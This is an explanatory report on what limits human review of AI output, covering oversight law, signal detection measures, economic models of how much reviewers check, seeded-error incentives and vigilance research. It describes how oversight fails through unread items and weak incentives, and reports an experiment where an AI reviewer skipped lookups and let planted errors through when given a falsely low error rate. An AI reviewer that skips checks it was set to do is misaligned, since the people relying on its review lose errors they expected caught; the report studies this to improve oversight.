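# What limits human review of AI output: cognitive capacity, or information, time, fatigue, automation bias and incentives?

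## What human review of AI is, and how to tell one bottleneck from another

Human review of AI means having people judge what an AI system writes, decides or proposes to do. Companies that build AI models use it to train and measure their models. Hospitals, banks and public offices use it as a safeguard, in which a person looks at the system's output and can correct, reject or stop it. In this report, "reviewer" means any of these people, whether their employers call them raters, annotators, approvers or overseers.

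Reviewers miss many errors. One explanation is that AI models now produce proofs, programs and analyses that few people could check unaided. But reviewers can also miss an error because they weren't given the document that exposes it, have too many other items to review, are tired, have already seen the AI's answer, or gain only extra work from catching it. The remedy depends on the cause. More time does little for someone who lacks the ability to judge the item, and hiring a better-qualified reviewer wastes money if nobody opens the file.

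### The main forms of review

In training and evaluation, reviewers rate answers. A developer shows a person two answers to the same question and asks which is better, or asks for a score, and repeats this many thousands of times. Some ratings train a second model to predict what people will approve of, and the developer uses those predictions to adjust the original model. Other ratings go into scores that developers use to compare models. If a rater prefers a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the model can learn to produce more fluent wrong answers.

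In label correction, a related job, an AI model proposes a label for each of many images, recordings or texts, and a person confirms or changes it. The reviewer usually sees the proposed label before forming a view, and checks many in a row, most of which may be right.

A newer form of human review is approving the actions of an agent, an AI model that uses software to do things such as run commands, edit files and send messages. Before a risky step, the software pauses for a person to approve or reject it. Some organisations require approval only above a certain level of risk and otherwise have someone watch the agent's activity and interrupt when needed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes matching oversight to the stakes in this way, and notes that watching is difficult because the monitor needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones.

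The kind of human review that most concerns lawmakers is when a person signs off a decision that an AI system has helped to prepare. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that scans head images for bleeding and marks suspicious regions, while a radiologist reads the same images and makes the diagnosis. A loan officer with a credit score and a recruiter with a ranked list of applicants are in a similar position. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human does not inherently produce better outcomes and should not serve to shift blame away from the system.

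According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on its output, interpret that output, and override or stop the system. Under the July 2026 amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

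### Two senses of "cognitive capacity"

When people say that human review fails for lack of cognitive capacity, they may mean either of two things.

They may mean that the reviewer cannot judge the item at all. Someone who reads no Hungarian cannot tell whether a Hungarian contract contains the clause that the AI's summary reports, even with an extra hour. The term *capacity limit* is best kept for what a reviewer would still get wrong with all the relevant information, enough time, rest, no AI suggestion in view and good reason to try. A sensible definition of "enough time" is the time it takes to examine the item properly with the skills the reviewer already has. Without such a boundary, nobody would have a capacity limit, since most people could learn Hungarian in ten free years.

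Or they may mean that a person can attend to only so much in an hour. Suppose a programmer needs ten minutes to check a small change to a program, and nearly always finds the fault when there is one. The programmer can check six changes an hour. If AI agents send sixty an hour, the programmer must either give each change one minute or leave nine out of ten unread. Either way, the programmer will miss most of the faults, although none was beyond the programmer's understanding.

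People can pay attention to only so much per hour, so the programmer's failure is in one sense cognitive. In practice it is more like a shortage of time, because nine more programmers would fix it, as would a filter that sends only the riskiest changes for review. Neither would help the person with the Hungarian contract if the nine new colleagues couldn't read Hungarian either. So when an author concludes that people "cannot keep up" with AI, it matters which sense of capacity the author means.

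### Relaxing one condition at a time

A reviewer who missed an error may sincerely blame a lack of time, but the cause could have been trust in the AI. An experiment can test such explanations by improving one condition, for example by giving reviewers more time or hiding the AI's suggestion, while holding everything else fixed. If the miss rate (the share of real errors that reviewers let through) falls, that condition was a cause of the misses. The *binding bottleneck* is the condition whose improvement would most increase the share of errors caught, with the other conditions as they are.

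The effect of relaxing one condition depends on the state of the others. Suppose a reviewer has ten seconds per item and no access to the source documents. Supplying only the documents may bring no improvement, because there is no time to read them, and neither may extending the time to five minutes, because there is nothing to read. Together, the two results could be misread as evidence that neither time nor information matters and that the reviewer is unable to do the job. Supplying both at once would show otherwise. A null result from relaxing one condition therefore rules it out as a bottleneck only in the circumstances of the experiment.

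So no single comparison of this kind measures a capacity limit, which is whatever limit remains after every other condition has been relaxed. Few studies relax them all. A useful partial check is the unaided baseline, which measures how well the same or similar reviewers do on the same items without seeing the AI's suggestion. If a reviewer finds a fault alone but misses it when the AI has marked the item correct, the reviewer had the capacity to find it.

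All of this assumes that somebody knows which items are faulty. Experimenters often ensure this by planting known errors (seeded errors) among ordinary items. Outside the laboratory, people may disagree about the true answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring software provider that sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups as the standard of fairness. It is unclear whether the employer's overseer must accept that standard, and without an agreed standard it is hard to prove that the overseer followed the machine into an error. The paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove such influence in law. Regulators could also use controlled tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes their options, which range from simple checklists to costly empirical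 trials of whether oversight works. Finding out whether people press an override button when they should requires a trial, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

### What a reviewer needs in order to be effective

Which conditions should one relax? A good starting list comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a paper by computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met:

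- *Causal power.* The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing fails this condition, and so does an office where everyone ignores the overseer's objections.
- *Epistemic access.* The overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control.* The overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. A person without sleep may lack this, and so may a person whose task is so dull that any normal mind would wander.
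- *Fitting intentions.* The overseer wants to reduce the risk, and has no conflicting interest that gets in the way.

On their account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and to be effective that person also needs fitting intentions. They find that Article 14 covers the first three conditions fairly well but has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions. That gap matters because weak motivation among reviewers is one suspected cause of missed errors.

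Sterz and colleagues also discuss factors that help or hinder oversight and mark which conditions each one affects. These assignments cover the suspected causes well. The table lists them alongside an experiment that could test each cause.

| Suspected cause of missed errors | Conditions affected, after Sterz and colleagues | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability to judge the item (lack of expertise) | epistemic access, sometimes causal power | give the same items, in the same conditions, to more expert reviewers |
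| Missing information | epistemic access | supply the documents or logs, with time to read them already in place |
| Too little time | epistemic access, in extreme cases causal power | lengthen the time per item |
| Fatigue | epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions | place the same items early or late in a shift, at random |
| Automation bias | epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions | hide the AI's suggestion until the reviewer has answered |
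| Weak incentives (lack of motivation) | epistemic access, self-control, fitting intentions | reward reviewers for catching errors |

Automation bias, in the fifth row, means following a machine's wrong suggestion, or missing what it failed to flag, instead of checking for oneself.

Every row contains epistemic access. This is reasonable as a description, since a tired, hurried or complacent reviewer does end up knowing too little about the item. It is a drawback for diagnosis, because an overseer who lacked epistemic access may have been incapable, uninformed, rushed, exhausted, over-trusting or indifferent, and a diagnosis should distinguish between these. The four conditions describe what an organisation must have in place. They were never meant to identify which one failed in a particular case, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that some links between factors and conditions still need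 considerable empirical research.

Each factor can also either improve review or weaken it. Accountability should make overseers more attentive, but if they must file a report after every override and doubt that their explanation will satisfy anyone, it is easier to leave the machine's output alone.

### Catching an error as four steps

To catch an error, a reviewer has to read the item, have the evidence that shows it is wrong, recognise the error, and then correct, reject or report the item. If any step fails, the error goes through.

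Gaube and colleagues divide the work similarly. In their framework, the relevant information must be available, the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible. They count failing to look as a failure of detection. Reading is a separate step here because software can often record whether a reviewer opened an item and for how long, but nobody can observe recognition directly.

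Put invented but not absurd numbers on the steps. Of 100 errors, the reviewer reads the items that contain 40. In 70% of those cases the necessary evidence is at hand. Given the evidence, the reviewer recognises the fault 90% of the time, and then acts on it 95% of the time. The share caught is

0.40 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.24,

or 24%. An observer who saw only this result might well conclude that the reviewer is no good at spotting errors. Yet the reviewer spots nine out of ten when in a position to do so. Raising a step from its present rate *p* to perfection multiplies the share caught by 1/*p*, so the weakest step has the most to give:

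| Step | Present rate | Share caught if this step alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the item | 0.40 | 60% |
| Having the evidence | 0.70 | 34% |
| Recognising the fault | 0.90 | 27% |
| Acting on it | 0.95 | 25% |

Perfect recognition, which no training could achieve, would raise the share of faults caught from 24% to 27%. Doubling the share of items read, from 0.40 to 0.80, would raise it to 48%. Reading is therefore the bottleneck in this example. With other numbers, the bottleneck could be a different step. If reviewers read everything and had all the evidence but recognised only one fault in five, we would first suspect their ability, though fatigue or the AI's suggestion could also cause the low figure.

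Multiplying the rates is sound as long as each rate refers to the errors that survived the step before it. But the steps are not independent in practice, so it is unsafe to assume that changing one rate leaves the others unchanged. Reviewers may skip the long and difficult items first. If they would recognise faults in those items only half as often (0.45 instead of 0.90), doubling the reading raises the share of errors caught to 36%, not 48%. Or an employer may double the reading without adding hours, so that each item gets half the time. If recognition then drops from 0.90 to 0.60 for all items, the share caught is 32%. Later steps can also affect earlier ones. A reviewer whose objections never lead to anything has less reason to read the next item carefully, and how much checking a reviewer will choose to do is a question for economic theory as well as psychology.

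### Telling sound output from faulty output

The four steps don't account for sound output that a reviewer wrongly flags. A reviewer who rejected every item would catch every error but be useless. Measuring how well a reviewer separates faulty output from sound output therefore requires two numbers: the *hit rate*, the share of faulty items the reviewer flags (one minus the miss rate), and the *false alarm rate*, the share of sound items the reviewer flags.

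Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, turns these two rates into two more informative quantities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the oversight of AI. The theory starts from the idea that each item gives the reviewer some impression of faultiness, stronger or weaker. Faulty items give a stronger impression on average, but impressions are noisy and the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags an item when the impression exceeds some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from faulty and sound items, in units of their standard deviation. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point where neither answer is favoured. The formulas are

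d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. A positive c means that the reviewer wants a good deal of evidence before flagging, and a negative c that the reviewer flags readily.

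Suppose one reviewer, Ines, flags 60% of the faulty items and 10% of the sound ones, while another, Tom, flags 30% of the faulty items and 2% of the sound ones. For Ines, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.53 and c is 0.51. For Tom, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so d′ is again 1.53, but c is 1.29. Tom misses 70% of the errors and Ines misses 40%, but their equal d′ means they are equally good at telling faulty items from sound ones. Tom's higher c means he demands more evidence before he flags an item. If he lowered his criterion to hers, he would catch about as many errors as she does and raise about as many false alarms. Telling him that a false alarm does little harm might therefore work at once, whereas training him to spot errors would not address the reason he misses more than Ines.

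The percentage of correct judgments would not show this and could mislead. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items are faulty, an error prevalence of 5%. Ines catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 95 sound items, so 88.5% of her judgments are correct. Tom catches 15 and wrongly flags 19, so 94.6% of his are correct. A manager who ranked them by accuracy would put Tom well ahead, though he missed 35 errors and she missed 20. Wixted (2026) gives a similar example in *Signal Detection Theory*, from a test of memory for faces. One participant scores 84% correct and the other 74%, yet their sensitivity is about the same.

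Where people put the criterion depends on what they are told and what they stand to gain or lose. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that instructions about reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict without changing how well they distinguish the guilty from the innocent. They add that when factory inspectors detect fewer faulty goods late in a shift, the cause is usually a changed criterion, which is relevant to long watches and rare errors. They also caution that d′ is independent of the criterion only if the impressions from both kinds of item follow normal distributions with equal spread. Graded confidence ratings can test that assumption, but simple yes-or-no judgments cannot.

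*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment that used both measures to compare different kinds of support. In it, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of sixteen words. Some worked alone. Others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without an explanation, and one group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d′. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than those who worked alone, and this shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. The group with tools and no recommendation showed no significant shift. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to the criterion.

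A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme that was really there, so d′ measured how well people solved the puzzle, not how well they told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The groups also differed in how long they took, from an average of 29 seconds with a bare recommendation to 49 seconds with the exploration tools. Benk and Miller varied only the interface, so it caused the difference in criterion, but it may have done so partly by making people hurry.

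A gap in misses can come from the criterion alone, but sensitivity (d′) doesn't isolate ability either, because it also depends on the evidence that reaches the reviewer. A first-rate accountant without the invoices will have a d′ near zero on false invoice totals. Inattention also lowers d′. Stanislaw and Todorov list lapses of attention among the things that make a person's impressions vary even when the item stays the same.

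Skipping items can greatly distort both measures. Suppose a reviewer who reads an item flags 90% of faults and 5% of sound output, which gives a d′ of 2.93 and a c of 0.18. If the same person reads only 40% of the items and approves the rest unread, the overall hit rate falls to 36% and the false alarm rate to 2%, so d′ falls to 1.70 and c rises to 1.21. Judged by these figures, the reviewer seems less able and far more reluctant to object, but neither their ability nor the threshold they apply to the items they read has changed. To find that out, someone would have to make sure that the reviewer read every item, and then measure again.

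## What theory predicts about how much a reviewer will check

A reviewer who approves items unread may be acting sensibly. Checking takes time, most of the output may be sound, and the harm from a missed error often falls on somebody else. Economists and mathematicians have worked out how much a sensible person would check under these conditions, and the answer can be nothing, even for someone who finds nearly every fault they look for.

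### Checking as a search

*Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) traces the mathematics of search to Bernard Koopman and colleagues, who worked on antisubmarine warfare during the Second World War. Koopman (1957) later published the part about how best to distribute search effort. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an October preprint by an independent researcher, applies the mathematics to a person checking an AI draft.

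The draft contains a fault with probability q. If the fault is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time this reviewer needs to find it. When κ is 5 minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of faults, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%.

A fault that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. A fault that gets through costs c minutes later, when somebody has to undo the damage, and c is larger than R. (This c is a cost and has nothing to do with the criterion c of signal detection theory.)

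How long should the reviewer keep looking? Another minute of checking costs one minute. To get its expected return, multiply the chance that a fault is present and still unfound, q·e^(−V/κ), by the chance of finding it in that minute, roughly 1/κ, and then by the c − R minutes that finding it saves. The return shrinks as the search goes on, and the reviewer should stop when it has fallen to one minute. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

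V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If the error rate is below q†, even the first minute costs more than it returns, and the best checking time is zero.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes, and c, the time needed to fix a missed fault, is 600 minutes. The threshold error rate q† is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. A reviewer would spend about 12 minutes checking each draft from an AI that errs in 10% of drafts, but would not check drafts from one that errs in 0.5%.

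| AI error rate | Best checking time | Miss rate | Faults that get through, per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 3% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 8% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 42% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 5 |

The last column contains the result that Lijo finds most surprising. As long as checking is worthwhile at all, a better AI makes the work faster but leaves just as many errors in it, because the reviewer checks for less time and this offsets the whole improvement. The miss rate rises from 3% to 100%. An auditor who tracked only that number would conclude that the reviewer was getting steadily worse, even though the reviewer's skill had not changed and they had made the best choice every time.

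### When somebody else pays for the error

So far the reviewer has weighed the full 600 minutes. Suppose instead that the reviewer bears only 60 of them, and customers or colleagues bear the rest. Then q† is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, and the reviewer stops checking altogether when the AI errs in 10% of drafts.

If the reviewer spent twelve minutes checking each draft, the organisation would lose about 18 minutes per draft on average, including the checking, repairs and missed faults. It loses 60 if the reviewer approves everything unchecked. But the reviewer personally loses only 6 minutes on average by approving a draft unchecked, and would lose nearly 14 by checking it properly. The reviewer therefore has an incentive not to check, even though their ability and the time they take to find a fault are the same as before.

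Ability still matters. If the reviewer is twice as fast, with a κ of 2.5 minutes, and the incentive stays weak, the threshold q† falls to 5%, and the reviewer checks for 1.7 minutes and catches half the faults. Restoring the full cost to the slower reviewer would do more, raising the share caught from zero to 92%, so with these numbers the incentive limits review more than speed does. The faster reviewer facing the full cost would catch 96% in under eight minutes.

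Skill is only part of κ, however. A draft with its sources beside each claim, or a program with tests attached, takes any reviewer less time to check. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Gérard Cachon, an operations economist at the school, also recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier. A low κ can therefore come from the reviewer's skill or from the sources and tests supplied, and the formula doesn't separate the two.

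Lijo's formula also has no capacity limit in the strict sense, since anyone who searches long enough finds everything. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) separately derive the same kind of stopping rule, and elsewhere in their model they include a share of errors that no amount of review removes. If the stopping rule is combined with such a limit and half of the faults are beyond the reviewer, each minute of checking returns half as much, q† doubles to 1.7%, and the best checking time at a 10% error rate falls from 12.3 minutes to 8.9. Reviewers who cannot recognise many of the faults therefore have good reason to check for less time, so part of their inability will look to an observer like a lack of effort.

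Bartolucci and Vivo focus mainly on queues. When drafts pile up, a minute spent on one delays all those behind it, so each minute of review causes more total delay as the backlog grows. Their reviewer wants to catch errors but is short of time. The reviewer glances at each draft, guesses how likely it is to be wrong, and checks it only if that risk exceeds a threshold. In one of their worked cases, drafts arrive at the same rate but more of them look risky. The threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer now passes a draft with a 25% chance of error without checking it.

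A shortage of time can also cancel out gains in accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because applicants now use AI. Even if better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

Some models also let the worker decide whether to use the AI. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person accepts the AI's answer whenever their own advantage in accuracy is smaller than the effort required divided by what they stand to gain or lose, so they may knowingly defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), the worker can do the task by hand, hand it to the AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. The choice can change abruptly with skill at checking, so two people of almost equal skill may behave quite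 differently. A little more skill can even make the institution worse off, because someone who used to do the work by hand may start delegating it before they can check it well enough.

### Why a more reliable AI makes checking dearer

If reviewers check too little because they gain too little from it, an employer could pay them for correct results. But the better the AI, the more this costs, because when the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who does nothing also delivers nearly perfect work and collects nearly the same pay. In 2025 Cachon and Hamsa Bastani, also of Wharton, named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may respond by limiting its use of AI, by dropping human checks and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It may do any of these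 even where people and AI together would give the best results.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which a more accurate AI lowers human effort, sometimes by enough that the person and the AI together perform worse. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues reached a similar result, described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, and saw it as a reason to leave some decisions with people even when the AI decides better. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find the same problem in investment, where better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm must pay more to prevent shirking.

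In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove how fast the cost grows. In their model, the AI's error rate is p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which the employer cannot see, and corrects an AI error with probability q(e). Pay can depend on whether the final output is right but can never be negative.

The simplest case has q(e) = e and an effort cost of ½e². The output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, so it is right with probability 1 − p(1 − e). If the employer pays w for each correct item, the reviewer's expected gain is

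w[1 − p(1 − e)] − ½e²

More effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate wp and the cost of effort at the rate e, so the reviewer chooses e = wp, where the two rates are equal. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer must pay w = 0.8/p, which is 8 per correct item when the AI errs 10% of the time, 80 at 1%, and 800 at 0.1%. The effort costs the reviewer only 0.32 in each case.

At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who does nothing can expect 79.20 per item, and one who works at an effort level of 0.8 can expect 79.84. Only 0.64 of that depends on the reviewer's work, and the rest pays for items that the AI got right anyway. The general theorem is that whenever pay is linear in accuracy and the reviewer is risk-neutral, keeping effort above any fixed level requires an expected payment of at least a constant times 1/p, where p is the error rate. Checking a random sample of the outputs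 doesn't help, because the reward still depends on errors that are rare.

Yin and colleagues also argue that under any scheme based on accuracy alone, pay must grow as the AI's error rate p falls, though the growth may be as slow as the logarithm of 1/p. This second theorem is weaker than it sounds, because its proof assumes a single payment rule that must sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who can change the rule as the AI improves can do much better. At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer could offer one bonus of about 980 for a batch of 1,000 items without a single mistake. The reviewer would again choose an effort of 0.8, and expected pay would be about 0.80 per item instead of 800. The scheme has serious drawbacks, since somebody must establish the truth about all 1,000 items and nearly one careful batch in five earns nothing through bad luck.

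The ban on negative pay also matters, because without it a fine of 0.8/p for each missed error would induce the same effort, and basic pay of 0.48 per item would cover the work and the expected fines. At an error rate of 0.1%, however, one missed error would cost the reviewer the basic pay for more than 1,600 items. Few people would take such a job, although a surgeon or an auditor who can lose a licence over one mistake already works on somewhat similar terms.

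### Paying for seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the employer pays reviewers a bonus b for each seeded error they correct. With probability ρ (rho), the employer replaces the AI's output with a wrong answer and keeps the right one on file. Reviewers don't know which items are seeded, so they have to decide how carefully to check all of them.

In the simple case, extra effort now raises expected pay at the rate ρb, so the reviewer chooses e = ρb, which no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. If the employer seeds 5% of items (ρ = 0.05) and pays a bonus of 16 (b = 16), effort is 0.8 and the expected bonus per item is 0.05 × 0.8 × 16 = 0.64.

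| AI error rate | Expected pay per item for an effort of 0.8, paying for correct output | The same, paying for seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.84 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 79.84 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 799.84 | 0.64 |

Seeding affects the reviewer as a less reliable AI would, but the planted mistakes do no damage as long as the employer removes them afterwards. The table leaves out the cost of making them.

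Seeded items encourage checking only if the reviewer cannot recognise them before doing the work. A reviewer who recognises them perfectly will check those items, approve the rest unchecked, and still look excellent in the employer's records. Partial recognition reduces effort too. If it leads a reviewer to put the chance that an ordinary item is seeded at 80% of the true probability, the reviewer will put 80% of the intended effort into that item. Yin and colleagues suggest planting genuine AI mistakes that earlier reviewers caught, since nothing about these looks artificial. Altered outputs are easier to produce in quantity but also easier to spot. Where reviewers only flag items and need not correct them, a bonus for hits with no penalty for false alarms would also lead them to flag items on weaker evidence, and the easiest way to earn it would be to flag everything.

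The paper's experiments use real survey and protein data, but the reviewers are simulated and behave as the model assumes, so the experiments don't test how people respond to such bonuses. In one test, the simulated reviewers made only a quarter to three quarters of the effort the employer had planned for, and the scheme still beat the alternatives.

### What could prove the theory wrong

All these models assume that reviewers weigh downsides against benefits and choose what suits them best. Lijo's model also assumes that a draft contains at most one fault that matters, that reviewers raise no false alarms, and that they decide in advance how long to look.

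The least realistic assumption may be that reviewers know the AI's error rate. In practice they act on what they believe it to be, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how misjudging an AI's capability affects how much effort people put in. In Lijo's example, suppose the AI errs in 10% of drafts but the reviewer thinks it errs in 1%. The reviewer checks for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes and misses 85% of the faults instead of 8%. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra missed faults turn that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would lose only about 7 minutes. An observer might well call the 50-second check automation bias, but a sensible person with that belief would do the same.

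Correcting the belief takes a large audit. Someone must check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no fault in any of them to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. Measuring a reviewer's own parameters is no easier. Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases, and estimate a 9% chance that the clinician detects an AI error. That estimate rests on a single case, because the clinician and the AI together matched the experts on 15 of the 38 cases and the AI alone matched them on 14.

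The theory does make predictions that experiments could refute:

| Change | Prediction | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Make missed errors cost the reviewer more | longer checks, fewer misses | checking time stays the same |
| Understate the AI's error rate | faster work, more misses | work is no faster, or misses fall |
| Use a better AI and state its true error rate | checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate | checking time falls in proportion to the error rate, or not at all |
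| Make outputs easier to check | fewer misses and less total time, missed faults included | misses stay level or rise |
| With a very reliable AI, pay for seeded errors instead of accuracy | effort recovers | effort is equally low under both |

Some of these failures would be more serious than others. The logarithm depends on the search curve, and Lijo shows that it disappears under other plausible curves. The prediction about understated error rates holds for any curve, so if it clearly failed, that would cast doubt on the basic idea that reviewers weigh the time and effort of checking against its benefit. If reviewers checked for longer when the stakes were higher but missed just as many errors, the problem would be their ability or information rather than their effort.

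Lijo tested two of the predictions, but with an AI model as the reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs and could look up as many as nine lines in company accounts. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, which makes a full check worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. When told the true rate, the model checked more as the rate rose. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either no lines or all nine, switching between the two at a stated rate of between 2% and 5%, whereas the formula predicts a gradual increase. When the instructions gave the rate as 3% but it was actually 30%, wrong figures survived in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the stated rate was true. Every missed error came from a review in which the model had not looked up a line that would have exposed it. These results fit the theory's account of over-trust,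 but few human reviewers are given explicit values for a lookup and a missed error.

In the theory, reviewers miss rare errors because they decide not to look. They may also look and still miss an error, because their perception and judgment adapt to a long run of correct items. Both explanations predict more misses as the AI improves, and researchers cannot tell them apart from logs of accepted and rejected items. An experiment can distinguish them if it records or fixes how long reviewers look and varies only how often errors occur.

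## Experiments on sustained attention, fatigue and rare errors

Psychologists have run experiments on missed rare events since the 1940s. In vigilance experiments, people watch a display for a long session while experimenters track how many signals they catch over time. In visual search experiments, people look for a target in hundreds of pictures, and experimenters vary how often it appears. People can usually find these targets when they are fresh and expect to see them, so inability does not explain why they miss more as the session goes on or as targets become rarer.

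### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They had extensive training and strong reasons to try, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book.

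Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test that Mackworth devised, in which a 6-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface, one step per second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and the watcher had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

Detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. In later studies it usually ended within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. People who took a break after the first half-hour recovered fully.

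Mackworth also had some people wait for a telephone message while they watched. After an hour, they received a message urging them to try harder, and detection rose sharply. But warning people to watch closely for extra skips during a supposed danger period had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) classes the telephone call as an interruption, so it may have worked by breaking the monotony, whatever the message was. Since a phone call provides no rest, exhaustion cannot fully explain the earlier misses.

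### Does attention run out, or does it go elsewhere?

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued that watching for rare signals is hard mental work that gradually drains a limited resource people need to process what they see. The main rival theory is that this resource stays the same but people devote less of it to the task. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that attention may drift to other thoughts because self-control fails or because the person lets it drift.

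Letting attention drift can be sensible, because someone who watches a pointer closely cannot plan a holiday at the same time. After ten minutes without the pointer skipping, planning the holiday may seem a better use of the next minute. People's minds can also wander without their choosing it, and they may not notice that it has begun.

Breaks help, but both theories predict that. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Jenkins gave some watchers a 30-second pause every five minutes, which greatly reduced the decline. Half a minute seems a short time to refill a drained resource, but the depletion theory does not specify how fast the resource refills. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) criticises the theory as vague given its popularity.

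Rewards and motivation make a better test, because wanting to do well does not restore a depleted resource. Mackworth found that telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decrement. In visual search, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that more motivated people lose less of their performance when targets are rare. These results favour disengagement but don't prove it, since a tired runner also speeds up when offered a prize. A reward would refute the depletion theory only if it prevented the decrement throughout a long watch.

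People may also report fewer signals as a session goes on because they started out expecting too many and are learning the true rate, rather than because they are tired or bored. Craig (1978) analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this explanation. A watcher who learns that signals are rare will demand more evidence before reporting one, which is known in signal detection theory as a higher criterion.

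### What changes during a long watch

In principle, sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) should show whether people see less or only report less. Early studies mostly found a stricter criterion and little loss of sensitivity. But See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had fallen in most of the conditions.

Part of that fall may be an artefact. Many watchers make almost no false alarms even at the start, so that number cannot drop much further. If they then become stricter about what they report, only their hits drop noticeably, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) demonstrated this with a task in which people had to spot the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in the names of other animals, which tempted people into false alarms. Comparing responses to the targets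 and these decoys showed that people had become stricter but their sensitivity had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but don't think this justifies dismissing every reported loss of sensitivity.

Lapses of attention lower both hits and false alarms, because someone whose mind is elsewhere reports nothing. Approving items unread has much the same effect. The hit rate and false-alarm rate are therefore not enough to separate the effects of sensitivity, criterion and lapses.

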